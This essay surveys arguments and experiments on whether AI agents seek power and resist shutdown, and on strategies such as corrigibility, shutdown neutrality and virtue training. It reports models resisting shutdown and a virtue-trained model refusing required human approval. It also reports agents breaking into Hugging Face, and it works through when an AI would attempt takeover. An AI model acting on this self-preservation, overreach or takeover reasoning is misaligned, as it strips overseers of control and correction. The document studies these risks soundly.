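Researchers could separate these explanations by running copies of the agents in a sealed simulation. They could explain the scoring rules at the start of some runs and announce in others that nobody would score the work. An agent that attacked to understand the scoring should then stop attacking. To test for imitation, they could run each agent alone. If agents still attacked when they were alone, knew the rules and had no score to gain, a learned habit would be a better explanation than the pursuit of a high score.

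## Whether only consequentialist agents seek power

If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test would score them, they were gaining access as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals favour the same means, such as gaining power or surviving. It is the main reason it matters whether agents are inevitably consequentialists, because the usual arguments for it assume a consequentialist agent. If every capable agent is consequentialist, we should expect most of them to want power unless somebody has given them unusual goals. We would need a different argument to expect the same of agents that act from rules or traits.

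### The same means for different ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the best-known case for expecting agents to seek power. A robot that has been switched off can't fetch coffee, make paper clips or prove theorems, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to survive. They argued that nearly any goal also gives it a reason to acquire resources, information and greater intelligence, and to keep its present goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats most of these as forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

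Bostrom combines this with the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits, and turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying them.

More power isn't always useful, even to a pure consequentialist. An airline passenger who would rather land in another city has no reason to seize the controls if he can't fly the plane.

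### Counting end states

In 2021, Alex Turner (who later helped develop shard theory) and his colleagues formalized the idea mathematically. They studied agents that move through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. For most ways of assigning the rewards, the best policy tends to keep options open.

A small decision tree shows why. An agent can turn left, which leads only to end state A, or turn right and then choose between B and C. Suppose the three end states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

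| Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Better turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Turning right is better under four of the six assignments. The same is true of any three different values, because there are six ways to assign them and A gets the highest value in only two. With nine end states on the right, turning right would be better under nine assignments in ten. So if being switched off leads to A and staying on leads to all the other end states, staying on is better under most assignments.

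This result depends on treating every shuffle as equally likely. If developers have trained an agent to value A most, it will turn left no matter how many other assignments favour turning right. The result also depends on how we divide the future into end states. If B and C differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, they count as one end state, and the odds of turning right fall to even.

Tarsney adds that theorems of this kind assume the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards, and often assume a particular sort of world. In one earlier theorem, for example, the world consists of separate regions among which the agent divides its resources. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems do not strongly support fears of catastrophe.

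### Comparing positions by power

Tarsney tries to prove a more general result. His agents maximise expected utility, but he assumes very little about what they want: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among those outcomes, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He measures the power of a position by the range of probabilities that an agent there could give to the outcomes.

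In the simplest case, one position offers everything another does and more. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose the position that offers more. If that position extends the range of options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is certain to prefer it and will take at least a small risk to reach it.

With some idealisation, this covers survival, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, as a destroyed one would, or do something else. It also covers free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

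Few real choices are this simple, because taking one option usually closes off others. Tarsney gives an example with four possible outcomes and two positions that can't be ranked. In the "veto" position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the "boost" position, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each.

| What the agent wants | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
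|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, and one that is hard to please wants the boost. We therefore can't say which position more agents would choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that when we know this little about agents' goals, no ranking of every possible position by power can predict their choices.

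A position with more options doesn't always attract more agents. In another of his examples, one path leads to a single gamble in which outcome A is more likely than B. The other path leads to a choice between two gambles, but B is more likely than A in both. Outcome C is equally likely in all three gambles. Agents that prefer A to B take the first path and agents that prefer B to A take the second, so half of them turn down the extra choice.

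### A prize that nearly every agent would want

The thesis is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position than having absolute power, and being close to it is nearly as attractive.

Whether the agent tries to take total control depends on its chance of success and how much it values its present situation. Suppose an AI values total control at 1, a failed takeover at 0 and its present situation at 0.3. It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 30%. If its present situation is worth 0.95, it will wait until the chance is above 95%. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative about a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for total control and ambition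 carries heavy risks.

Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way, as would probably happen between us and an AI whose goals we disliked.

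Tarsney claims only that the thesis contains some truth. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Promoting a goal and keeping it

In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Gallow warns that some definitions of power make the thesis true but uninteresting. If power means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, of course it is useful. Tarsney's definition doesn't mention the agent's ends, but he admits that his first results are fairly elementary.

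In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and that agents have a reason to do whatever promotes their goals. Sharadin accepts that agents have such reasons, but argues that neither of the two main accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on "fit", supports the claim about resources. He concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence shouldn't worry us unless somebody produces a better account.

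This is a bigger problem for Bostrom's way of putting the argument than for predicting what a machine will do. Tarsney's proofs compare expected utilities and don't use the idea of promotion. If taking over a power station has the highest expected utility, an agent that maximises expected utility will do it, whether or not that counts as promotion. But Bostrom's conclusion, as Sharadin states it, is only that the agent has *a* reason to acquire resources, and other reasons could outweigh it.

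Philosophers have used the same form of argument to reach much more hopeful conclusions. On a common reading of Kant that Sharadin mentions, people have limited abilities and will sometimes need help whatever their goals, so they have a reason to want a world where people help each other. An AI that depended on people would have a similar reason to cooperate, but only while it needed them.

Goal preservation faces a separate objection, which philosophers call the timing problem. Bostrom expects a machine that wants as many paper clips as possible to resist any change to that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paper clips. If the machine allows the change anyway, it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has the goal afterwards. So it never seems to neglect a goal it has at the time.

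The obvious reply is that allowing the change is itself a choice, which the machine makes while it still wants paper clips and can foresee that the change will lead to fewer of them. (Tarsney avoids the issue by assuming that his agents are certain their utilities won't change.) The reply works for an agent that cares now about how many paper clips there will be later, but not for one that aims only to act in a certain way for as long as it has that aim. So this part of the thesis, at least, seems to need an agent that cares about future outcomes.

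### A friend who turns out slightly wrong

Instrumental convergence is most alarming when training goes slightly wrong. If developers try to make an AI that maximises human flourishing but it ends up maximising something slightly different, its best plan might still begin with taking over the world. Supporters of virtue-guided AI ask whether the same would happen if developers tried to make a loyal friend and got the loyalty slightly wrong.

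Suppose an AI takes its friend's side in every argument, even when he is plainly mistaken. That is a fault, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to seek power. A possessive AI, however, might try to control whom its friend meets and where he goes. It would want that power because it is possessive, even if it had no distant goal.

Whether an AI that values loyalty seeks power also depends on whether it tries to be loyal today or to maximise its loyal acts over time. Suppose it can perform ten loyal acts a year for ten years, or spend five years gaining influence and then perform 100 a year for the other five. Gaining influence first leads to 500 loyal acts instead of 100. An AI that maximises the total would therefore neglect its friends for five years, while one that does each day what a loyal friend would do would never start gaining influence. Similarly, an AI that wanted as much equality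 as possible might gain enough power to impose it on everybody. An AI committed to treating people as equals could hardly do this, because it would have to rule over them.

Tarsney briefly considers agents that like or dislike certain actions for their own sake. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power won't seek it, however useful it would be, so if such agents are possible, no goal is certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it. Suppose a third of agents refuse power on principle, a third want it for its own sake, and a third judge actions only by their results. If power would help the last group, two thirds of all agents will seek it.

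This argument holds only while we don't know what the agents are like. Developers who have trained an AI to respect other people's decisions know something about what it is like, although they can't be sure the training worked.

### Ten minutes of sweets

Some consequentialists would also have little interest in ruling the world. One example is a superintelligent child who cares only about eating as many sweets as possible in the next ten minutes. Taking over a sweet factory would eventually get the child far more sweets, but it would use up the ten minutes. The child would also have no reason to mind a plan to change its goals fifteen minutes from now.

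We can work out how much preparation is worthwhile. If an agent has time *T* left, and some preparation would multiply its rate of success by *m*, the preparation pays off as long as it takes less than

*T*(1 − 1/*m*).

A child who cares only about the next ten minutes should therefore spend less than five of them arranging to eat twice as fast, while one who cares about the next year could spend up to six months. But arranging to eat ten times as fast would justify spending almost nine of the ten minutes. Fast software might do a great deal in nine minutes, so a short horizon protects against power-seeking only if gaining power is slow.

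### Hard tasks with no natural end

Others reply that whether an agent seeks power depends more on the difficulty of its task than on its motive. Organising Sam's party takes little power, but protecting people from every other dangerous AI is very hard and never finished, and becoming powerful may well be the easiest way to start. If a loyal AI hands such a task to an inner planner, as in the nested picture, that planner will discover this just as a paper-clip maximiser's planner would.

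An AI that stopped looking once it had a good enough plan would be less worrying, since it wouldn't take extra power just to raise its chance of success slightly. A loyal friend might also refuse the job. But the reply shows that an agent whose ultimate motive isn't consequentialist can still seek power if it gives a strong planner an open-ended task and doesn't restrict the plans.

### Training models on Aristotle

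*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) tested how training in virtue affects language models. As in the earlier study of four constitutions, the models learned to imitate answers that a model had rewritten to fit a constitution. The virtuous constitution, based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, tells an AI to judge instructions before following them and to refuse to degrade itself. The subordinate constitution follows Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave" and, like the constitution of the same name in the earlier study, leaves ultimate goals to humans.

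Some of the training was directly about oversight, including a question on whether the AI would be happy for humans to monitor its every move. The AI declined in the answer written under the virtuous constitution and welcomed the monitoring in the one written under the subordinate constitution.

The researchers then measured four things:

- They asked whether the models would say each of 779 statements about matters such as power, oversight and self-improvement.
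- They had another AI play a colleague who pressed the model to give up authority, tools or independence. A judge scored how hard the model held on, from 1 to 10.
- They gave the model emails announcing a decision, for example to replace it or to require approval for its actions, and counted how often it acted against the decision.
- They had an employer order something that the company's own expert had called unlawful or unsafe, and counted how often the model authorised it.

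The table gives the results for versions of Qwen3.5-35B, an Alibaba model. The "helpful only" version had no constitution, and the "minimal" version had only brief instructions such as "Be virtuous".

| Version | Risky answers to the statements | Holding on under pressure | Acted against decisions | Authorised harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 50% | 4.8 | 54% | 18% |
| Virtuous | 50% | 6.0 | 51% | 9% |
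| Minimal virtuous | 47% | Not tested | 44% | 9% |
| Subordinate | 29% | 3.9 | 29% | 63% |

The version with the subordinate constitution gave up control more readily but was about seven times as likely as the version with the virtuous one to authorise harmful acts. Del Pinal and colleagues also argue that subordination trades off against the well-being of AI systems, if they have any, because virtue ethics holds that a rational being needs independence to flourish. This argument is philosophical, and the experiments don't measure well-being.

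The paper's title looks too strong given the results for the "helpful only" model, which had no constitution. The virtuous version did no worse than that model on two of the three measures of existential risk. It clearly resisted more only when a colleague pressured it. Results were similar on a larger model, Mistral Large, where the virtuous version acted against decisions 43% of the time, compared with 52% for the helpful-only version and 20% for the subordinate one.

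Virtue training looks riskier when applied to a model that has already had ordinary safety training. When Del Pinal and colleagues trained such a model, based on the small Mistral 7B, on 1,000 additional virtue examples, its risky answers rose from 32% to 53%. The same amount of subordinate training cut them to 15%.

These experiments test behaviour as well as stated beliefs, but the behaviour is mostly reluctance to give up control, which is only part of seeking power. The workplace tests threaten something the AI already has or cares about, and they count even asking managers to reconsider as acting against their decision. The questionnaire is also broad, counting disagreement that doctors usually know best about medicine as a risky answer. The virtuous and subordinate versions of Qwen differed little on the statements about acquiring power (28% and 23% risky answers) but greatly on those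 about independence from human oversight (43% and 10%).

In one conversation, the virtuous version was reviewing documents for a law firm, and a partner suggested that a person approve each of its decisions. It argued that this would slow the work and hardly improve accuracy. When the partner said that approval would soon be compulsory, it refused to comply, asked for a written extension of its autonomy, and said it would press for a way to get urgent documents past any technical barrier.

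Its arguments were mainly about results, as we would expect if it wanted autonomy in order to do the job well. But it had also been trained to value independence, and it may have looked for practical reasons afterwards. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling it that human approval would be instant and would catch real mistakes. If it still refused, it would be holding on to power it didn't need for the job.

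## What each answer implies for making AI safe

Most plans for making AI safe assume an answer to one or both questions. Someone who expects every powerful AI to be a maximiser has few options, because such an AI has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it. Someone who answers no to either question can try to build an AI that lacks this reason or has stronger reasons to accept correction.

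### If both claims are true

Suppose a water company puts an AI in charge of its reservoirs, and the AI maximises the amount of water it delivers. The engineers notice that it is draining a marsh they want to protect. Switching it off or changing its goal would reduce the amount of water it delivers, so it has a reason to prevent both, and to hide the state of the marsh. It may understand that the engineers never wanted the marsh drained, but its goal doesn't include what they want.

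In 2015, Soares and colleagues called the kind of AI they would prefer "corrigible". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their conditions: a corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it changes.

One way to get a maximiser to accept shutdown is to make shutdown worth as much to it as staying on. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains that if the agent has complete preferences, any small change in the value of either option upsets this balance. If both options are worth 100 and heavy rain raises the value of staying on to 101, the AI has a reason to resist shutdown. If a drought lowers it to 99, the AI has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming the engineers. Armstrong has proposed a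 correction that would keep the two values equal as circumstances change, but an AI that is exactly indifferent has no reason to repair a broken off switch.

Another approach is to have the AI pursue whatever the engineers want while leaving it unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks that opening a sluice has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Opening the sluice would then do 2 units of good on average. If the engineers know which it would be and will stop the AI only to prevent harm, letting them decide would do 6. But the AI may have less reason to defer if it can read a gauge that they can't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown even when it wants the same outcomes as a rational human, if either of them sees only part of the situation. Letting them communicate a limited amount can make the AI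 defer even less.

If people can't correct a maximiser, they have to get its goal right the first time. Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI that wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so that we could safely let it run the future without us. In a 2025 essay written when he was about to join Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that even this AI would probably take over the world, because it would judge that leaving quarrelsome and fallible humans in charge was unlikely to give the best results. He also accepts that if an AI pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough, we would find the resulting world almost worthless.

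Yudkowsky and Soares think developers using current methods will fail to build either a sovereign or a corrigible AI. As Carlsmith describes their argument, at least one of the strange drives that training produces is likely to be open-ended, meaning the AI can always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy. If developers can't get the goal right or correct it later, the remaining option is not to build such an AI. They want governments to stop development everywhere, because one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

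Carlsmith replies that an AI with an open-ended drive may still not attempt a takeover. It might be satisfied with its situation, dislike the methods it would have to use, or fear what would happen if it failed. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overlook these reasons because they imagine an AI so dominant that taking over has almost no downside for it.

Thorstad adds that a request to shut down can change what an AI wants to do. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request may be evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an AI that cares at all about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Neither reason would make the water maximiser comply, but Thorstad argues that anyone who expects catastrophic resistance has to argue that real AI systems will care as little about people's wishes as it does.

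Experiments don't settle this. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, carried on anyway in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. This suggests that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority, but a maths test gives an AI little reason to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a project involving Thornley, inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, which should allow tests on a wider range of tasks.

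### If intelligence does not need agency

If a system can be highly intelligent without steering anything, developers can build predictors and let people act on the predictions. The water company's engineers could ask the predictor how each sluice setting would affect the marsh, then set the sluices themselves. The predictor would have no goal of its own that correcting it could interfere with.

This would be most limiting when there is no time to consult a person. If a fault spreads through an electricity grid in seconds, an engineer can't read a forecast and decide what to do in time. Even with plenty of time, human decision-makers cost money and may approve plans they don't understand. But we could give up ambitious agents and still have useful ones. Carlsmith thinks AI systems with short-term aims could do a great deal, including watching other systems for suspicious behaviour and helping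 with safety research.

The strategy's main weakness is that it binds only the people who adopt it. A rival can still build an agent, and so can anyone who steals a careful laboratory's predictor. Carlsmith mentions a related fear that attack will be easier than defence, so the first person to build a ruthless AI could overpower a world of cautious ones. He doesn't think anyone has defended this view adequately, and he hopes safe superintelligent systems could help people deal with the problem if it is real.

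### Motives about actions

Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe without having long-term goals that we would be happy to see it pursue as hard as possible. He would rather build AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI would check whether each action follows the instructions, much as Nadia checks whether a statement is a lie. It wouldn't try to maximise its obedience over time, so it would obey an order to shut down even though it couldn't obey any orders afterwards.

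If somebody told this AI to make money for ten years, it would plan ahead and work around obstacles, but it would care about the money only as part of following the instruction. Carlsmith thinks companies will want AI that can plan for years, but he sees no strong commercial demand for AI that wants to shape the rest of the universe's history.

He expects mistakes to matter less in motives about actions than in long-term goals. A program can recognise nearly every photograph of a cat even if its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours, but the difference would matter much more if we asked it for the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, suppose training gives an AI a concept of honesty that differs from ours only about surprise parties. If it uses the concept to reject dishonest plans, it will sometimes spoil a party, but if it tries to fill the future with as much honesty as possible,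 it has a reason to seek power whether or not its concept matches ours.

Carlsmith admits that this is an intuition, not a proof, and discusses two main problems. One is that a strong planner may find loopholes in its rules, especially when it has many possible routes to power, so he also wants to restrict what AI systems can do. The other is how much weight to give each rule. An AI that cares too little about honesty will lie when the stakes are high, while one that cares too much may refuse useful work because of a tiny chance of misleading someone.

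He is encouraged by how well current models behave in situations that differ from their training, though he wrote that before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is somewhat less reassuring. But his main hope is that people can use AI of intermediate ability to find better methods. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power.

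### Virtues, rules and obedience

In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), Ngo objects that users could tell an obedient AI to do terrible things to others, such as committing terrorism or helping a dictator. His worry has some support. Del Pinal and colleagues trained one version of Qwen to be subordinate and another to be virtuous, and the subordinate version authorised far more harmful acts.

Ngo also rejects training AI to have its own goals for the world or to follow fixed rules. An AI with its own goals would come into conflict with people who don't share them, or who don't trust it to keep its word once it has power. Fixed rules are safer but too rigid, since something harmless for one AI to do might be very harmful if a million did it. He suggests training AI to have virtues similar to those he would like politicians to have, such as integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty. An AI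 with a rule against lying might still mislead people with true statements, while an honest AI would try to make sure they understood.

One reader asked whom the AI should be kind to and what it should be dutiful towards. Another would rather have a "cold consequentialist calculator" in charge of American air safety than an AI with an admirable character, because what matters is whether planes crash. Somebody replied that a superintelligent calculator whose only goal was to prevent crashes would destroy every plane and everyone able to build one. Neither side described the best version of the other's AI, since a good safety official would think hard about crashes and still refuse to falsify a report.

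A more serious difficulty is that a virtuous AI might resist correction. Ngo expects such an AI to keep its values when someone tries to retrain it to do harm, so companies might even release models for anyone to modify. He counts this as an advantage, but if training produced an AI whose idea of kindness was slightly wrong, it might resist the engineers trying to fix it as firmly as it would resist a terrorist. Ngo concedes that virtues give AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether the training worked.

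Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude combines these approaches. A commenter on Ngo's post calls it "very much a virtue ethics document", and Anthropic leaves most decisions to Claude's judgement, explaining its reasons and describing the character it hopes Claude will have. But it also sets a few fixed rules, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, however persuasive the argument. On correction, Anthropic is closer to Carlsmith than to Ngo. Claude may object openly, but it should not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when its ethical judgement favours doing so.

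This division makes sense if judgement usually works better than rules but one bad judgement about a weapon could kill thousands of people. It also lets engineers fix a character that turned out slightly wrong, provided the priority on oversight survives training better than the rest of the character does.

### An agent that will not pay to stay on

Thornley looks for a safeguard that would work even if attempts to give an AI good motives failed. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything an agent does and everything that happens to it until shutdown. Its length is the number of time steps it lasts.

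An agent of this kind that likes paper clips would rather make five in one step than four in one step. But it has no preference between making four in one step and making five hundred in two steps. Its preferences have a gap here, like the gap between the egg and the wedding album, except that adding paper clips to either option never gives the agent a preference.

Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between options if it chooses between them at random. He argues that this agent still wouldn't resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will last. It might last one step or two whether or not it resists, so it can compare resisting with not resisting for each possible length. In his example, the agent gives up one paper clip at the first step if it resists.

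| Option | Paper clips if it lasts one step | Paper clips if it lasts two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser would compare the average outcomes and resist. Thornley's agent would allow shutdown, because this gives it one more paper clip than resisting would, whether it lasts one step or two. The only advantage of resisting is a better chance of lasting two steps, and the agent doesn't prefer a longer life. Similarly, someone who has no preference among five flavours of ice cream won't pay a dollar to change the odds of getting each one. Thornley calls this property neutrality. It applies whenever resisting uses resources, and resisting nearly always takes time and energy.

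The agent also has to be able to plan ahead. Thornley's fuller rule gives each option *X* the score

Σ *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ),

where *X*ₗ is what the option leads to if the agent lasts *l* steps, *u*ₗ is the value of that result, and the sum covers every possible length without regard to its probability. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. Now suppose an agent that earns money for its user can take $1 at once or invest it and receive $3 at the second step. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

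In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used Thornley's method to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model meets the same choice 32 times without remembering its earlier answers, and it earns less each time it repeats a length. It does best by choosing the length at random and then earning as much as possible within that length. The researchers then gave the models a new kind of question, in which a model could give up points to make a later shutdown more likely.

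| Result | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the longer trajectory | 99.5% | 49% | 79% | 50% |
| Chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was its likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training therefore carried over to a situation the models had not practised. But it only roughly halved the chance that they would give something up to influence shutdown, and Thornley's theory requires that chance to be zero. If an agent had an independent 30% chance of resisting each of ten shutdown attempts, it would have a 97% chance of resisting at least once. An agent that always gave its most likely answer would do much better. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which the researchers had not intended. The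 models were answering multiple-choice questions, and Cullen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on agents doing realistic computer tasks.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button for a longer run and collect 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a neutral one presses it half the time and averages about 50 coins. The loss grows with the number of coins it could have collected. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best possible performance over a run of the same length. Thornley would reply that agents in the real world choose between gambles, where his scoring rule lets them invest. Even so, an agent that gives no weight to lasting longer will sometimes miss a benefit its owner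 wanted.

Neutrality can also fail to prevent resistance. An agent might build a paper-clip factory on top of its off switch simply because the site is convenient, though people could guard against that by installing several switches. Or it might think that surviving after a fight would show how powerful it is. If that led it to expect ten paper clips instead of two from resisting and lasting two steps, resisting would score 10 and allowing shutdown 4. Thornley answers that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

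The agent might also build other agents that resist on its behalf. Thornley thinks it would usually copy itself, producing more neutral agents, and that making a different kind would take a training process people could notice. This is plausible while people understand what their agents are doing, but less so if thousands of agents are already training one another.

### If competition is the main reason to build agents

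If people build agents mainly because their rivals do, they could agree to stop. Suppose two companies can each sell an adviser or an agent. Each earns 10 if both sell advisers and 6 if both sell agents. If only one sells an agent, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each company earns 2 more by selling an agent, whatever its rival does, so both sell agents and earn 6. A tax or legal liability of 3 on agents would make advisers the better choice for both, and each would earn 10.

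But the tax has to apply to both companies. If they are in different countries and only one country imposes it, the untaxed company will sell agents and the other will be left with 4 or less. An agreement between countries would also need inspectors. They would struggle to enforce a ban on agents alone, because a short program can turn a predictor into an agent. They could much more easily find the enormous data centres that train leading models, but limits on training would restrict predictors too.

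### If the premise is wrong

Each strategy depends on a belief about AI that could turn out to be false.

| Strategy | What it assumes | What happens if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Give a maximiser the right goal | Developers can get the goal exactly right | The AI pursues a wrong goal and resists correction |
| Stop development | Any superhuman AI built soon would probably be disastrous | People wait longer for benefits they could have had safely |
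| Build predictors | Intelligence doesn't bring agency with it | People trust a system that has hidden aims |
| Train rules or virtues | These motives survive powerful planning | The AI behaves well until it finds a way round them |
| Train neutrality about shutdown | Gaps in preferences last | The AI starts paying to stay on |
| Coordinate against agents | Competition is what produces agents | Permitted systems become agents anyway |

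A mistaken halt would be easier to reverse than a mistaken attempt at a perfect maximiser, because people could start building again. It could still do great harm, since some people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. If building predictors is the mistake, the harm depends largely on how they fail. If they are merely too weak for difficult work, developers will soon find out and nobody need be harmed. If a highly intelligent predictor turns out to have aims of its own, it may look just like a safe one until people rely on it.

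Another risk of training in virtues or neutrality is that failures may appear late. An AI may allow shutdown in laboratory tests, but its first real chance to prevent shutdown may come after it has become much more capable. Thornley therefore presents neutrality as a third line of defence, behind good goals and a trained dislike of resisting shutdown.

Using several safeguards at once helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If the same flaw in training causes all their failures, that chance is 10%.
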